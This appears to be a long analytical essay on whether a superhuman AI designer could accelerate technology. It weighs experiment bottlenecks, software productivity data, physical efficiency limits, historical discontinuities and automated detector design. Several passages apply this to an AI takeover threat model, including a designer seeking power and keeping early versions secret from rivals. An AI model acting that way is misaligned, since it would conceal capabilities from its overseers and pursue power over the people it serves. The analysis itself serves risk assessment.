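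The history of gene editing suggests that people sometimes lose more time by not thinking of an experiment than by running it. CRISPR, now a standard method for editing genes, began as part of the immune system of bacteria. Amodei notes that scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for editing. A designer who had made the connection in 1990 would have needed some experiments to prove it, but would have avoided much of the wait. However, this example is chosen with hindsight and leaves out the many odd features of bacteria that turned out to be useless. A designer in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out from among them.

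### The dispute over a century of progress in a decade

The best-known argument for fast progress is Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that AI is likely to compress a century's worth of technological progress into ten years, even under conservative assumptions. They estimate that the amount of cognitive work AI systems can do in place of humans is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even if improvements slowed to half their present rate, AI research capacity could still overtake that of all human researchers and then grow by the equivalent of another million times as many researchers within a decade. Their conclusion doesn't require AI systems to improve their own software, and they think it would hold even if computing power soon stopped growing.

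In their growth model, a tenfold speed-up takes about 21.5 times the research input, and this could happen quickly. If AI systems did as much research as all human researchers together and their output then grew twentyfold in a year, the total would be about 21 times what people could do alone, almost exactly the required amount. But the relation between input and progress can't hold indefinitely. A millionfold increase in research input would make progress more than 30,000 times as fast as today, and the time experiments take would limit progress long before that. The dispute is over whether this limit would take effect before or after progress becomes ten times faster.

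Under Amdahl's law, research can speed up tenfold only if at least 90% of the work can go faster, even if the thinking takes no time. Someone who believes that thinking is 60% of research therefore has to reject the forecast, or expect AI to run more experiments at once or need far fewer of them. In Jones's model the requirement is lower because laboratories can move their budgets, but AI still has to take over about half of the research tasks that people do now. He expects enormous acceleration in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest acceleration in drug development and particle physics. He also doubts that tenfold progress in some fields would speed up the whole economy tenfold, since the slow fields would hold back the average.

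Amodei agrees that experiments limit biology but is more hopeful than Jones. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up many others, such as a new way to measure or edit cells, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they could come ten or more times as often if there were many more talented researchers. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. He adds that many could have been made years earlier, that successful projects are often small and cheap, and that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

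These are good reasons to think intelligence matters in biology, but they don't establish the factor of ten. Scientists who have made one great discovery usually get better laboratories and students, which would help them make another even if skill mattered less than Amodei thinks. He calls his own predictions educated guesses. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the risks of AI, he keeps his 2024 definition of powerful AI, under which a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He also argued in the 2024 essay that AI systems building better AI systems would matter less than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit progress outside AI.

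Ajeya Cotra expects even faster progress. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she argues that superhuman AI agents will probably have molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after they start inventing technologies for themselves. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, finds it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they did all AI research. But it objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular physical technology would be to develop, even with unlimited AI labour. It suggests choosing one technology, specifying what the AI systems can do, and then estimating the time and resources they would need.

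The one public example Epoch AI could think of concerns building. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could produce, and calculated that its capacity could double in weeks. This challenges the assumption that building must always be slow. But the design exists only on paper, and the main experiments in solar power are already over. The calculation provides no estimate of how many tests a new technology would need.

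### Measurements from software

An AI system should gain most from speed in software, since programming is mostly thinking and a test may take only seconds. Most of the measurements also come from software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a task that the company gives each new version of its AI model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

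Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up in real AI training, because the figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. It also doesn't show whether Claude has learned to need fewer trials, because it measures how fast the final code runs, not how many versions Claude tried. A system that tried thousands of mediocre ideas could score as well as one that picked a few good ones.

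In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance. The agents closed 97%, but they spent 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as many as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Nobody knows how far the two researchers would have got with ten times as long, so the result is evidence that AI can do a great deal of research at low cost, but not that it needs fewer trials.

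The closest to a direct measure of how well models choose experiments comes from Anthropic's records of its researchers at work. The company selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A designer that avoided some of the detours would need fewer trials, but these figures don't show that Claude would avoid more detours than it caused.

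Evidence about the overall pace of AI research is harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic later found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised.

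That percentage measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work went. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times faster. But Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, and presumably sped up some of that too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company's evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain significantly uncertain. Outsiders therefore can't yet turn Anthropic's figures into a reliable measure of pace.

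In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide the best evidence on how many more products get finished when work speeds up. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were privately using AI.

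With all three generations of tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a project). But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more versions to users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Developers chose when to adopt a tool, so matching can't remove every difference between users and non-users. As a check, the researchers ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI, and their estimate for the earliest AI tools can be compared with a field experiment from the same period. Releases are also a crude measure of progress, since a single release can contain one small correction or a year's improvements. But the drop from 180% to 30% is large, and Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work people still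 do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. Anthropic had the same problem when human review became a bottleneck for the code Claude was writing.

They use the size of the drop to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. Amdahl's law corresponds to 0.5 in Jones's model, so bottlenecks in software seem even stronger than the ones he assumed. With an elasticity of 0.25, infinitely productive machines in his first example would multiply the rate of progress by about 1.7 rather than 2.25. This is surprising because he expects AI to make an enormous difference in software.

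### What carries over to mature hardware

The measurements from software are a poor guide to how much a designer could improve a motor or pump. Code can run 52 times faster because its first version wasted most of the computer's time, whereas a good motor wastes only about a tenth of its electricity. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply elsewhere.

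The lesson about bottlenecks carries over better, but the bottlenecks differ. In software, the main bottleneck is people, and better AI systems could take over the reviewing and releasing as well. If they did, the gap between 180% and 30% might close quickly. Automating that work would not make a wear test on a bearing finish sooner. Hardware developers can run more tests at once or find a faster substitute, but the remaining tests take as long for a superhuman designer as for anyone else.

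A designer can save trials more easily on mature hardware because engineers understand it well. They have accurate models of motors and decades of test results, so a superhuman designer might get from one good motor to a slightly better one with very few prototypes. If it compressed ten years of development into six months, it would have the 91% motor nine and a half years sooner. Technologies with more room to improve are often newer, and engineers know less about how they behave, so a designer can skip fewer tests.

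## How limits change when the approach changes

A designer with little left to gain from a mature technology can abandon it and look for an approach with a higher limit. The argument from physical limits need not rule this out, because every proof of a limit assumes certain conditions and covers only the technologies that meet them. A new approach that drops one of those conditions can exceed the limit without breaking any law of physics. The gain depends on how high the next limit is and how long the change takes.

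### Solar cells with two layers

In 1961 the physicists William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell with a single junction, the boundary where the cell separates the charges that light frees. The material absorbs only photons (particles of light) with energy above a threshold called its band gap. Weaker photons pass through, while each stronger one frees an electron and loses its energy above the band gap as heat. A material with a smaller gap therefore absorbs more photons but wastes more of each one's energy, and a larger gap does the reverse. Even with the best band gap, the cell converts at most 33.7% of ordinary sunlight.

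The calculation assumes that the cell has one junction, that each photon frees at most one electron, that all the energy above the band gap becomes heat, and that no lens or mirror concentrates the sunlight. A tandem cell avoids the first assumption by stacking two materials. The upper one has a larger band gap and absorbs the higher-energy photons, while lower-energy ones pass through to the lower material. Silicon, with a band gap of 1.1 electronvolts, can keep at most 44% of the energy of a 2.5-electronvolt photon of blue-green light, but an upper layer with a gap of 1.7 electronvolts can keep up to 68%.

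In July, LONGi (2026), a Chinese solar panel maker, announced that a European test laboratory had certified its tandem cell at 35.5% efficiency. The lower layer is silicon and the upper one is a perovskite, one of a family of crystals that absorb light well. An earlier LONGi cell had reached 34.85%, and pv magazine's *Longi achieves 34.85% efficiency for two-terminal tandem perovskite solar cell* describes it as the first of its type with a certified efficiency above 33.7%. Stacked cells made from more expensive semiconductors had passed 33.7% years earlier.

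The new approach raises the limit, but not by much. LONGi puts the limit for silicon-perovskite tandems at 43%, which is 1.28 times the single-junction limit of 33.7%. Its tandem cell has reached 35.5%, compared with 28.13% for its best single-junction silicon cell, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. That is a 1.26-fold improvement, and the tandem could improve by another factor of 1.21 before reaching its limit. More layers would raise the limit again, and an infinite stack could convert about 69% of ordinary sunlight or about 87% of fully concentrated sunlight. Progress in solar cells therefore doesn't have to end at 33.7%.

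A higher limit also doesn't guarantee better performance. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) reports a record efficiency of 28.04% for tandems of perovskite and organic material, slightly less than the best silicon cell achieves with one junction. The perovskite layer needs both iodine and bromine, but these tend to separate under light, which lowers the voltage. The researchers added a molecule that keeps the two evenly mixed while the film forms, then turns into another molecule under light and holds them in place. Even so, the cell lost a tenth of its efficiency in 625 hours of continuous illumination. A sunny roof gets about that much light in four or five months, and makers of ordinary panels commonly guarantee them for 25 years.

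### Microscopes, heat engines and superconductors

Microscopists had a limit of their own from 1873, when the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate details closer together than about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 500 nanometres and an excellent lens with an NA of 1.4, d is about 180 nanometres, larger than many structures inside cells. Better lenses could reduce d only slightly, because the NA cannot exceed the refractive index of the material between lens and specimen, usually about 1.5.

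Abbe's limit applies when everything within one blurred spot shines at the same time. Super-resolution microscopy drops that condition with fluorescent molecules that the operator can switch on and off. In one method, only a few scattered molecules shine at once, so their blurs don't overlap and a computer can find the centre of each. If the blur has a width s and the camera collects N photons, the error in the position is about s/√N. With a blur of 100 nanometres and 400 photons, that is 5 nanometres. The microscope repeats the process thousands of times and combines the positions into one image. In another method, a ring-shaped beam switches off the molecules around the centre of the spot, which changes the formula to

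d = λ / (2 × NA × √(1 + I/Is))

where I is the intensity of the ring-shaped beam and Is is the intensity at which it switches off about half the fluorescence. Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on these methods.

Light in a super-resolution microscope still diffracts as Abbe described, and the new methods have drawbacks. Resolving detail ten times finer requires a ring-shaped beam 99 times as strong as Is, and halving the error in a molecule's position requires four times as many photons. Strong light destroys the dyes and harms living cells. The change of approach also took more than a century, partly because it needed lasers and dyes that nobody had in 1873.

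For engines that run on heat, the limit comes from the work of Sadi Carnot in the 1820s. An engine that takes in heat at the absolute temperature Th and gives off waste heat at Tc has an efficiency of at most

1 − Tc/Th

A heat engine using steam at 600 °C (873 kelvin) and cooling water at 20 °C (293 kelvin) can turn at most 66% of the heat it takes in into work. This limit holds for any fluid and any mechanism, so a designer who stays with heat engines can raise it only by changing the temperatures. It doesn't apply to a fuel cell, which turns chemical energy into electricity without first turning it into heat. A fuel cell's limit is the share of the fuel's energy that can become work, which for hydrogen at 25 °C is 237 out of 286 kilojoules per mole, or 83%.

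Fuel cells have gained less from escaping the Carnot limit than one would expect from these numbers. A heat engine with a source at about 1,750 kelvin has the same 83% limit, and hydrogen burns hotter than that. In practice, many fuel cells convert between 40% and 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, while the best gas-fired power stations exceed 60%. Fuel cells have other advantages, such as working well at small sizes, but a designer who switched to them only to escape the Carnot limit might not gain any efficiency.

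Experts sometimes mistake a limit on one mechanism for a limit on a whole technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case involving superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. After 1957, physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but that limit applied to only one mechanism. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about 30 kelvin. A related one worked above 90 kelvin the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

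### The speed of light

A designer can't escape some limits by changing the approach. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 299,792 kilometres a second. Under relativity, a faster signal would, for some observers, arrive before it was sent. The limit holds whether the signal consists of radio waves, electric pulses or gravitational waves. Measurements on entangled particles can agree across any distance, but nobody can use this agreement to send a message. The limit depends on relativity and the assumption that effects don't come before their causes, and a designer would have to overturn one of the best-tested theories in physics to drop these conditions.

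London is about 5,570 kilometres from New York, so a message needs at least 18.6 milliseconds to cross, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed and takes 28 milliseconds. This lower speed is a limit of one approach, and radio links or hollow fibres can exceed it. Before 1858, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message across, so changes of approach have already made short messages more than 20 million times faster. A superhuman designer could make them at most 1.5 times faster again, though it could perhaps organise its work so that fewer messages had to cross.

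### From piston engines to turbojets

Aircraft designers changed approach in the 1930s and 1940s. A piston-engined aircraft depends on a propeller, whose tips move faster than the aircraft. As the tips near the speed of sound, drag rises sharply and the propeller produces less thrust for its power. In April 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt set a speed record of 469 miles an hour. In 2017 the fastest piston-engined aircraft reached about 532, only 13% more, although by then almost the only people still trying to go faster with piston engines were racing enthusiasts.

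The turbojet has no propeller. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas drives a turbine on its way out. The turbine has to power the compressor, and only the energy left over can produce thrust. Suppose the compressor raises the air to four times its original pressure and the gas enters the turbine at 1,050 kelvin. The table shows the energy per kilogram of air if the compressor and turbine are equally efficient.

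| Efficiency of each part | Turbine supplies | Compressor needs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 207 kJ | 234 kJ | nothing: the engine cannot keep running |
| 70% | 242 kJ | 201 kJ | 41 kJ |
| 80% | 276 kJ | 176 kJ | 100 kJ |

An engineer who improved both parts from 50% to 60% would still have got no useful energy, yet going from 70% to 80% more than doubles it. This is one way a new approach gets a long, flat start to its S-curve. Hotter gas also helps, but it weakens the turbine blades. Germany's wartime jet engines, built with very little nickel or other metals needed for heat-resistant alloys, typically lasted 10 to 25 hours.

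As expected, the new approach was slower at first. The first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew in August 1939 and reached about 370 miles an hour, some 100 below the piston record. In November 1945 a British jet, the Gloster Meteor, raised the speed record to 606 miles an hour.

Even so, a better designer could have produced the turbojet sooner. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent in January 1930, but the Air Ministry would not fund him and he let the patent lapse in 1935. Private backers began funding him in 1936. His team ran an engine in April 1937, and an aircraft with one of his engines flew in May 1941. Of the 11 years from patent to flight, Whittle had almost no money for about six and spent the other five on engineering. A designer who recognised the idea's value and had the money could have saved most of the first six years. The other five included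 many failed tests of burners and turbine blades, where the limits on experiments apply again.

Even a very successful change of approach may not appear as a sudden leap. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined speed records and found only one advance in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976 worth more than ten years of earlier progress. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, put the record about 19 years ahead of the trend. The average gain then rose from 16 miles an hour per year to 129. On land, the first jet-propelled record car came just before the average gain rose from 1.8 miles an hour per year to 164.

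How soon a new approach pays off depends heavily on its limit. Suppose that the old technology has reached its limit and that the new one follows a logistic curve and starts at 10% of its own limit. If the new limit is m times the old one, the new technology overtakes after

t = (2.197 − ln(m − 1)) / (k × r)

With the values of k and r from the first section's example, this gives:

| New limit ÷ old limit | Share of its own limit the new approach must reach | Time to overtake | With ten times the effort rate |
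|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 45 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.28 (as for tandem solar cells) | 78% | 35 years | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 50% | 22 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 20% | 8 years | 10 months |

Real silicon-perovskite tandems overtook silicon within a few years because half of each tandem is a silicon cell that engineers had already perfected. An approach that needs entirely new parts lacks this advantage. If m is 1 or less, the new approach never overtakes the old one, however hard the designer works. We can't tell from the old technology's curve which values of m are available.

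Developers can also stop too early. In the model of Gans and colleagues, a start-up that succeeds after a little exploration has less reason to explore further, because a better version would replace a product that already earns money. A superhuman designer interested in power rather than sales might keep exploring. But arriving early isn't always worth much, as Christensen found with disk-drive makers that switched early to new components.

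### How often technologies have jumped

The AI Impacts study aimed mainly to find cases of progress far ahead of its trend. The researchers extended the past rate of progress to the date of a new record and counted how many years early the record came. For instance, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, the jump put it 95 years ahead of the trend. They called a jump large if it was at least a century ahead, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

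They examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained a large one. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including these six:

| Event | Change | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | A short message took hours instead of more than a week | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About five times as heavy as any earlier ship | about 400 |
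| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times as fast as the fastest liner | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Effect per unit of weight rose from about 2 to about 4,500 times that of TNT | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | about 500 |
| Superconductor that works above 90 kelvin, 1987 | Record temperature roughly tripled | 140 |

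The number of years depends on how fast the old trend was moving and how the researchers extended it, so it doesn't measure how much better the technology became. When the old trend was slow, a tripling can count as 140 years of progress. Warship sizes had been growing faster and faster, and against a curve with that shape, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some of the jumps were of little use. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Germany's Paris Gun, another of the ten, sent shells 25 miles up in 1918 but was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power, although AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

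By a rough count, six of the ten events involved a different working principle from that of the previous record holder: the two transatlantic cables, the aeroplane, the missile, the nuclear bomb and the ceramic superconductor. The other four, a pyramid, a ship, a bridge and a gun, were mostly much larger versions of things people already knew how to build. A developer can therefore get far ahead on some measures by spending more than anyone else.

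Grace shows that some of the jumps had been building up for years. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year, but they could not compete for the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were already far faster than ships. The jump would have astonished anyone who watched only ships, even though they could have predicted it by following the speed and range of aeroplanes. A superhuman designer's rivals would have the same problem, and it would be worse if the designer kept its early versions secret.

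The study's researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, starting from about ninety suggestions from online questions, conversations and other sources (AI Impacts, 2019). They found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends and treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately finds a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those jumps proved large and robust on closer study, the share would be 8%.

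For the takeover question, the rate of large jumps across many technologies matters more than the rate in any one. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per trend per thousand years. At that rate, 100 separate technologies would produce one jump every ten years. If a superhuman designer made progress ten times as fast and jumps came more often in proportion, there would be one a year. If the way the researchers chose their trends made the rate look four times too high, there would be one every four years. These figures are crude because the trends overlap and some go back thousands of years. They suggest that a superhuman designer could expect a few large jumps within a decade or two, but could not count on one in any particular field.

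Whether intelligence brings jumps forward depends on what was delaying them. Lack of support was the main reason eight years passed between the first and second transatlantic cables, and Grace suggests that the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus West Field, may have brought the link forward by years. The atomic bomb required the discovery of nuclear fission and then a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A mistaken belief about the limit may have discouraged people from looking for better superconductors. Intelligence would help most with mistaken beliefs and missed ideas, and less with a shortage of money or machinery.

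### Detectors designed by a search program

There is now some direct evidence about whether software can find approaches that people have missed. LIGO, an American observatory, detects gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as black hole mergers. It sends laser light down two arms four kilometres long and measures changes in their length smaller than the width of a proton. A simple version of this layout has a noise floor called the standard quantum limit. According to Caltech's *Generative Optical Design*, other layouts can get below that floor by making two kinds of quantum noise partly cancel. Physicists have known this since 1981, but there are so many possible layouts that useful ones are hard to find.

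*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) automated the search for detector layouts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to test one by one. The paper instead describes a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, with up to 463 adjustable settings. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so gradually making a mirror fully transparent removes it from the design. A program can therefore move from one layout to another by adjusting numbers, and can calculate which small adjustments will help.

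The program, Urania, started from thousands of mostly random designs and improved about a thousand at a time. It replaced a design whenever it found a better version, and it removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on a single processor. The designs hardly improved for long periods, then suddenly got much better when the program found a new strategy. The history of real technologies has similar flat stretches and jumps.

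Urania found 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. Krenn and colleagues first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each scientific goal, so any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. The best design for general use was up to 4.2 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, and the best design for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. The latter could observe about 69 times as many events, because it could detect them 4.1 times as far away and so cover 4.1³ times the volume of space.

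Nobody has built any of these detectors. The main comparison covers quantum noise and laser noise, but some simplified designs had far too much thermal noise from their mirrors, so the researchers had to optimise them again with longer cavities. They also say that others will need to study how easily operators could control the designs and how well the designs tolerate lost light. Adhikari gives a much smaller estimate for the existing observatory. He told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that LIGO could have been 10% to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the program's ideas.

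The results are still impressive evidence that experts miss things. Thousands of people have worked on LIGO over 40 years. According to Quanta Magazine, Adhikari's team needed months to understand one design, which added a three-kilometre ring for the light and probably relied on a theory that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Krenn's group had more complete success with another program, which found a simpler way to entangle particles that have never interacted. A team in China built that experiment in December 2024, and it worked.

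Understanding the results may become a bottleneck. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe* reports that many of the tricks in the detector designs still puzzle the researchers. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that people will need new tools to analyse such designs. The search itself is getting faster. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) replaces most of the slow physics simulation with a neural network, and within hours it found designs that beat those the older method took five days to find.

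Krenn and colleagues expect the method to work wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. The need for a reliable simulator seriously restricts changes of approach. All of Urania's designs rearrange known parts under known physics. If someone had run a similar search for superconductors in 1980, using a simulator based on the accepted theory, it would have rejected every material that superconducts above about 30 kelvin, including the ceramics that later broke the record. A simulator is built on its makers' beliefs about which conditions apply, so a designer that relies on it can find only new approaches consistent with those beliefs. To find others, the designer would have to question the theory and run experiments.

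### Estimating how hard a future technology is

People can sometimes show that a better approach exists long before anyone can build it. Exploratory engineering does this by using known physics to work out a detailed and plausible way to make a future technology. Tsiolkovsky's 1903 argument for liquid-fuelled rockets is one example. Epoch AI gives the example of the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1945 proposed relaying radio, television and telephone signals around the world with three satellites, about 19 years before this became possible.

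Clarke's idea follows from a short calculation. A satellite 42,164 kilometres from the centre of the Earth takes one day to complete an orbit, so above the equator it appears to stand still. Its signals can reach places up to 81 degrees away in each direction, an angle whose cosine is the Earth's radius divided by the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre. Two satellites therefore cover at most 325 of the equator's 360 degrees, while three cover all of it with room to spare and miss only the regions near the poles. The calculation doesn't depend on how the satellites are built, so Clarke could be right about the approach and its limit even though he was wrong about much of the engineering, including his picture of the satellites as space stations with crews.

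Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that a record of failed attempts might look much worse. But it argues that exploratory engineering is easier than ordinary forecasting because it only has to show that a workable path exists, given enough resources, not when anyone will follow it. The lack of timing is also its weakness as evidence about AI. Tsiolkovsky published his calculation in 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, and readers could not have used it to estimate the wait.

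Ajeya Cotra's prediction of molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two is about this wait. Epoch AI complained in July 2026 that hardly anyone had estimated how hard such technologies are to develop, and it considers the usual substitutes for an estimate inadequate. Forecasts of economic growth don't show when a particular technology will arrive. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence that machines built by AI systems would. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg went further by combining a published design for a self-copying space probe with a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could start to colonise every galaxy it can reach, but they didn't ask how much sooner AI systems could do it.

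Epoch AI argues that a cautious assumption can settle some questions about superintelligence, in reply to the objection that nobody can predict what one would do. Its example is a billion AI systems, each as good as the best human experts at almost every mental task. If an analysis showed that these systems could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then smarter systems presumably could as well. If it showed that they could not, smarter systems might still manage, and the analysis would at least show what extra ability they would need.

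An estimate of this kind would have to count the experiments that must be done one after another. If a technology needs 20 rounds of tests, each designed from the results of the last, and each round takes two months, development will take more than three years however many AI systems work on it. To finish within two years, the systems would have to cut the number of rounds to 12 or find a quicker test. Nobody knows how many rounds nanotechnology needs. Cotra's timetable may be right, but no such calculation supports it, or a sceptic's confidence that such technologies would take many decades.

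The reply shows that the limit of one approach isn't necessarily the limit of the field, so a sceptic can't conclude that a superhuman designer has nothing to gain there just because the current technology is mature. It doesn't show that a better approach exists or that the designer could reach it soon. Anyone who claims both should be able to name a candidate, calculate its limit and estimate how long the slowest tests needed for a working version would take. People can already do all of this for tandem solar cells, where the improvement is modest, but they have hardly started for near-light-speed spacecraft.

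## Combining components that are each near their limit

A designer who can't improve a system's components much may still be able to improve the system. People who make this reply to the argument from limits often conflate three claims: that small gains in several components multiply, that the same components can do more when linked differently, and that there are so many possible combinations that a tireless searcher will find much better ones. The first claim is the weakest when the components really are near their limits, while the other two depend on how good the existing combinations are.

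### Small gains that multiply

An airliner's range is a product of several factors. According to the Breguet range equation, an aircraft in steady cruise can fly a distance of

R = ηt × ηp × (h/g) × (L/D) × ln(W0/W1)

ηt is the share of the fuel's energy that the engine turns into mechanical energy, and ηp is the share of that mechanical energy that pushes the aircraft forward. The fuel holds h joules per kilogram, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. L/D is the wing's lift divided by the aircraft's drag. W0 and W1 are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, so their ratio depends on how much fuel the aircraft burns.

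With a thermal efficiency of 0.5, a propulsive efficiency of 0.7, kerosene at 43 million joules per kilogram, a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 and a weight ratio of 1.5, the range is about 11,200 kilometres. If a designer raised both efficiencies, the fuel's energy per kilogram, the lift-to-drag ratio and the logarithm of the weight ratio by 10% each, the range would grow by a factor of 1.1⁵, or 1.61, to about 18,000 kilometres, which is enough to reach almost anywhere on Earth.

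The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every factor can rise by 10%. The energy in kerosene hardly varies, so a designer who kept that fuel would have four gains instead of five, for a combined 46%. The factors also affect one another. Suppose that a longer wing raises L/D by 10% but makes the aircraft 5% heavier at the end of the cruise, and that the take-off weight can't rise. The extra structure then displaces fuel, the weight ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.43, and the range drops by 3%.

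A component can gain 10% only if it now stands at 91% of its limit or less. If five components are each at 95% and their contributions multiply, perfecting all of them multiplies performance by 1/0.95⁵, a gain of 29%, which is the most any designer can get from them. The table gives the largest possible improvement for other cases under the same assumption.

| Each component, % of its limit | 5 components | 10 components | 20 components |
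|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.22 times |
| 95 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 1.69 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 80 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 87 |

A long chain of nearly perfect components can still perform badly. Suppose that making a computer chip takes 500 steps and that each step leaves 99.5% of the chips intact. Only 8% of the chips survive all 500. Raising each step to 99.9% would save 61%, more than seven times as many. The process can therefore look mature when judged step by step, even while it wastes most of the chips. But chipmakers know this and have spent decades working on the last fractions of a per cent. Once 61% of the chips survive, even making every step perfect would less than double the output.

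In other systems, the weakest component sets the performance. Suppose a drone's battery could carry it 25 kilometres, its video link reaches 12 and its control radio reaches 10. The drone can strike at 10 kilometres, and even a perfect battery would not extend that range. Doubling the radio's reach would add only 2 kilometres, because the video link would then be the weakest component. A designer gains a lot only if the weakest component has a lot of headroom, and only until the next weakest becomes the limit. Many real systems fall between these two extremes. Under Amdahl's law, for instance, the times of successive steps add up, so the slowest step matters most but the others still count.

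### The same parts linked differently

A system can improve even when its components cannot, because its performance also depends on how they are connected. Suppose a machine has ten parts that each work 95% of the time, and it stops if any part fails. If failures are independent, the machine works about 60% of the time. Giving every part an identical spare raises that to 97.5%, because each pair works 99.75% of the time. The machine now fails about one-sixteenth as often, though no part has improved. Makers of airliners and power stations have long used spares, so a designer working in those fields today would need to find less obvious rearrangements.

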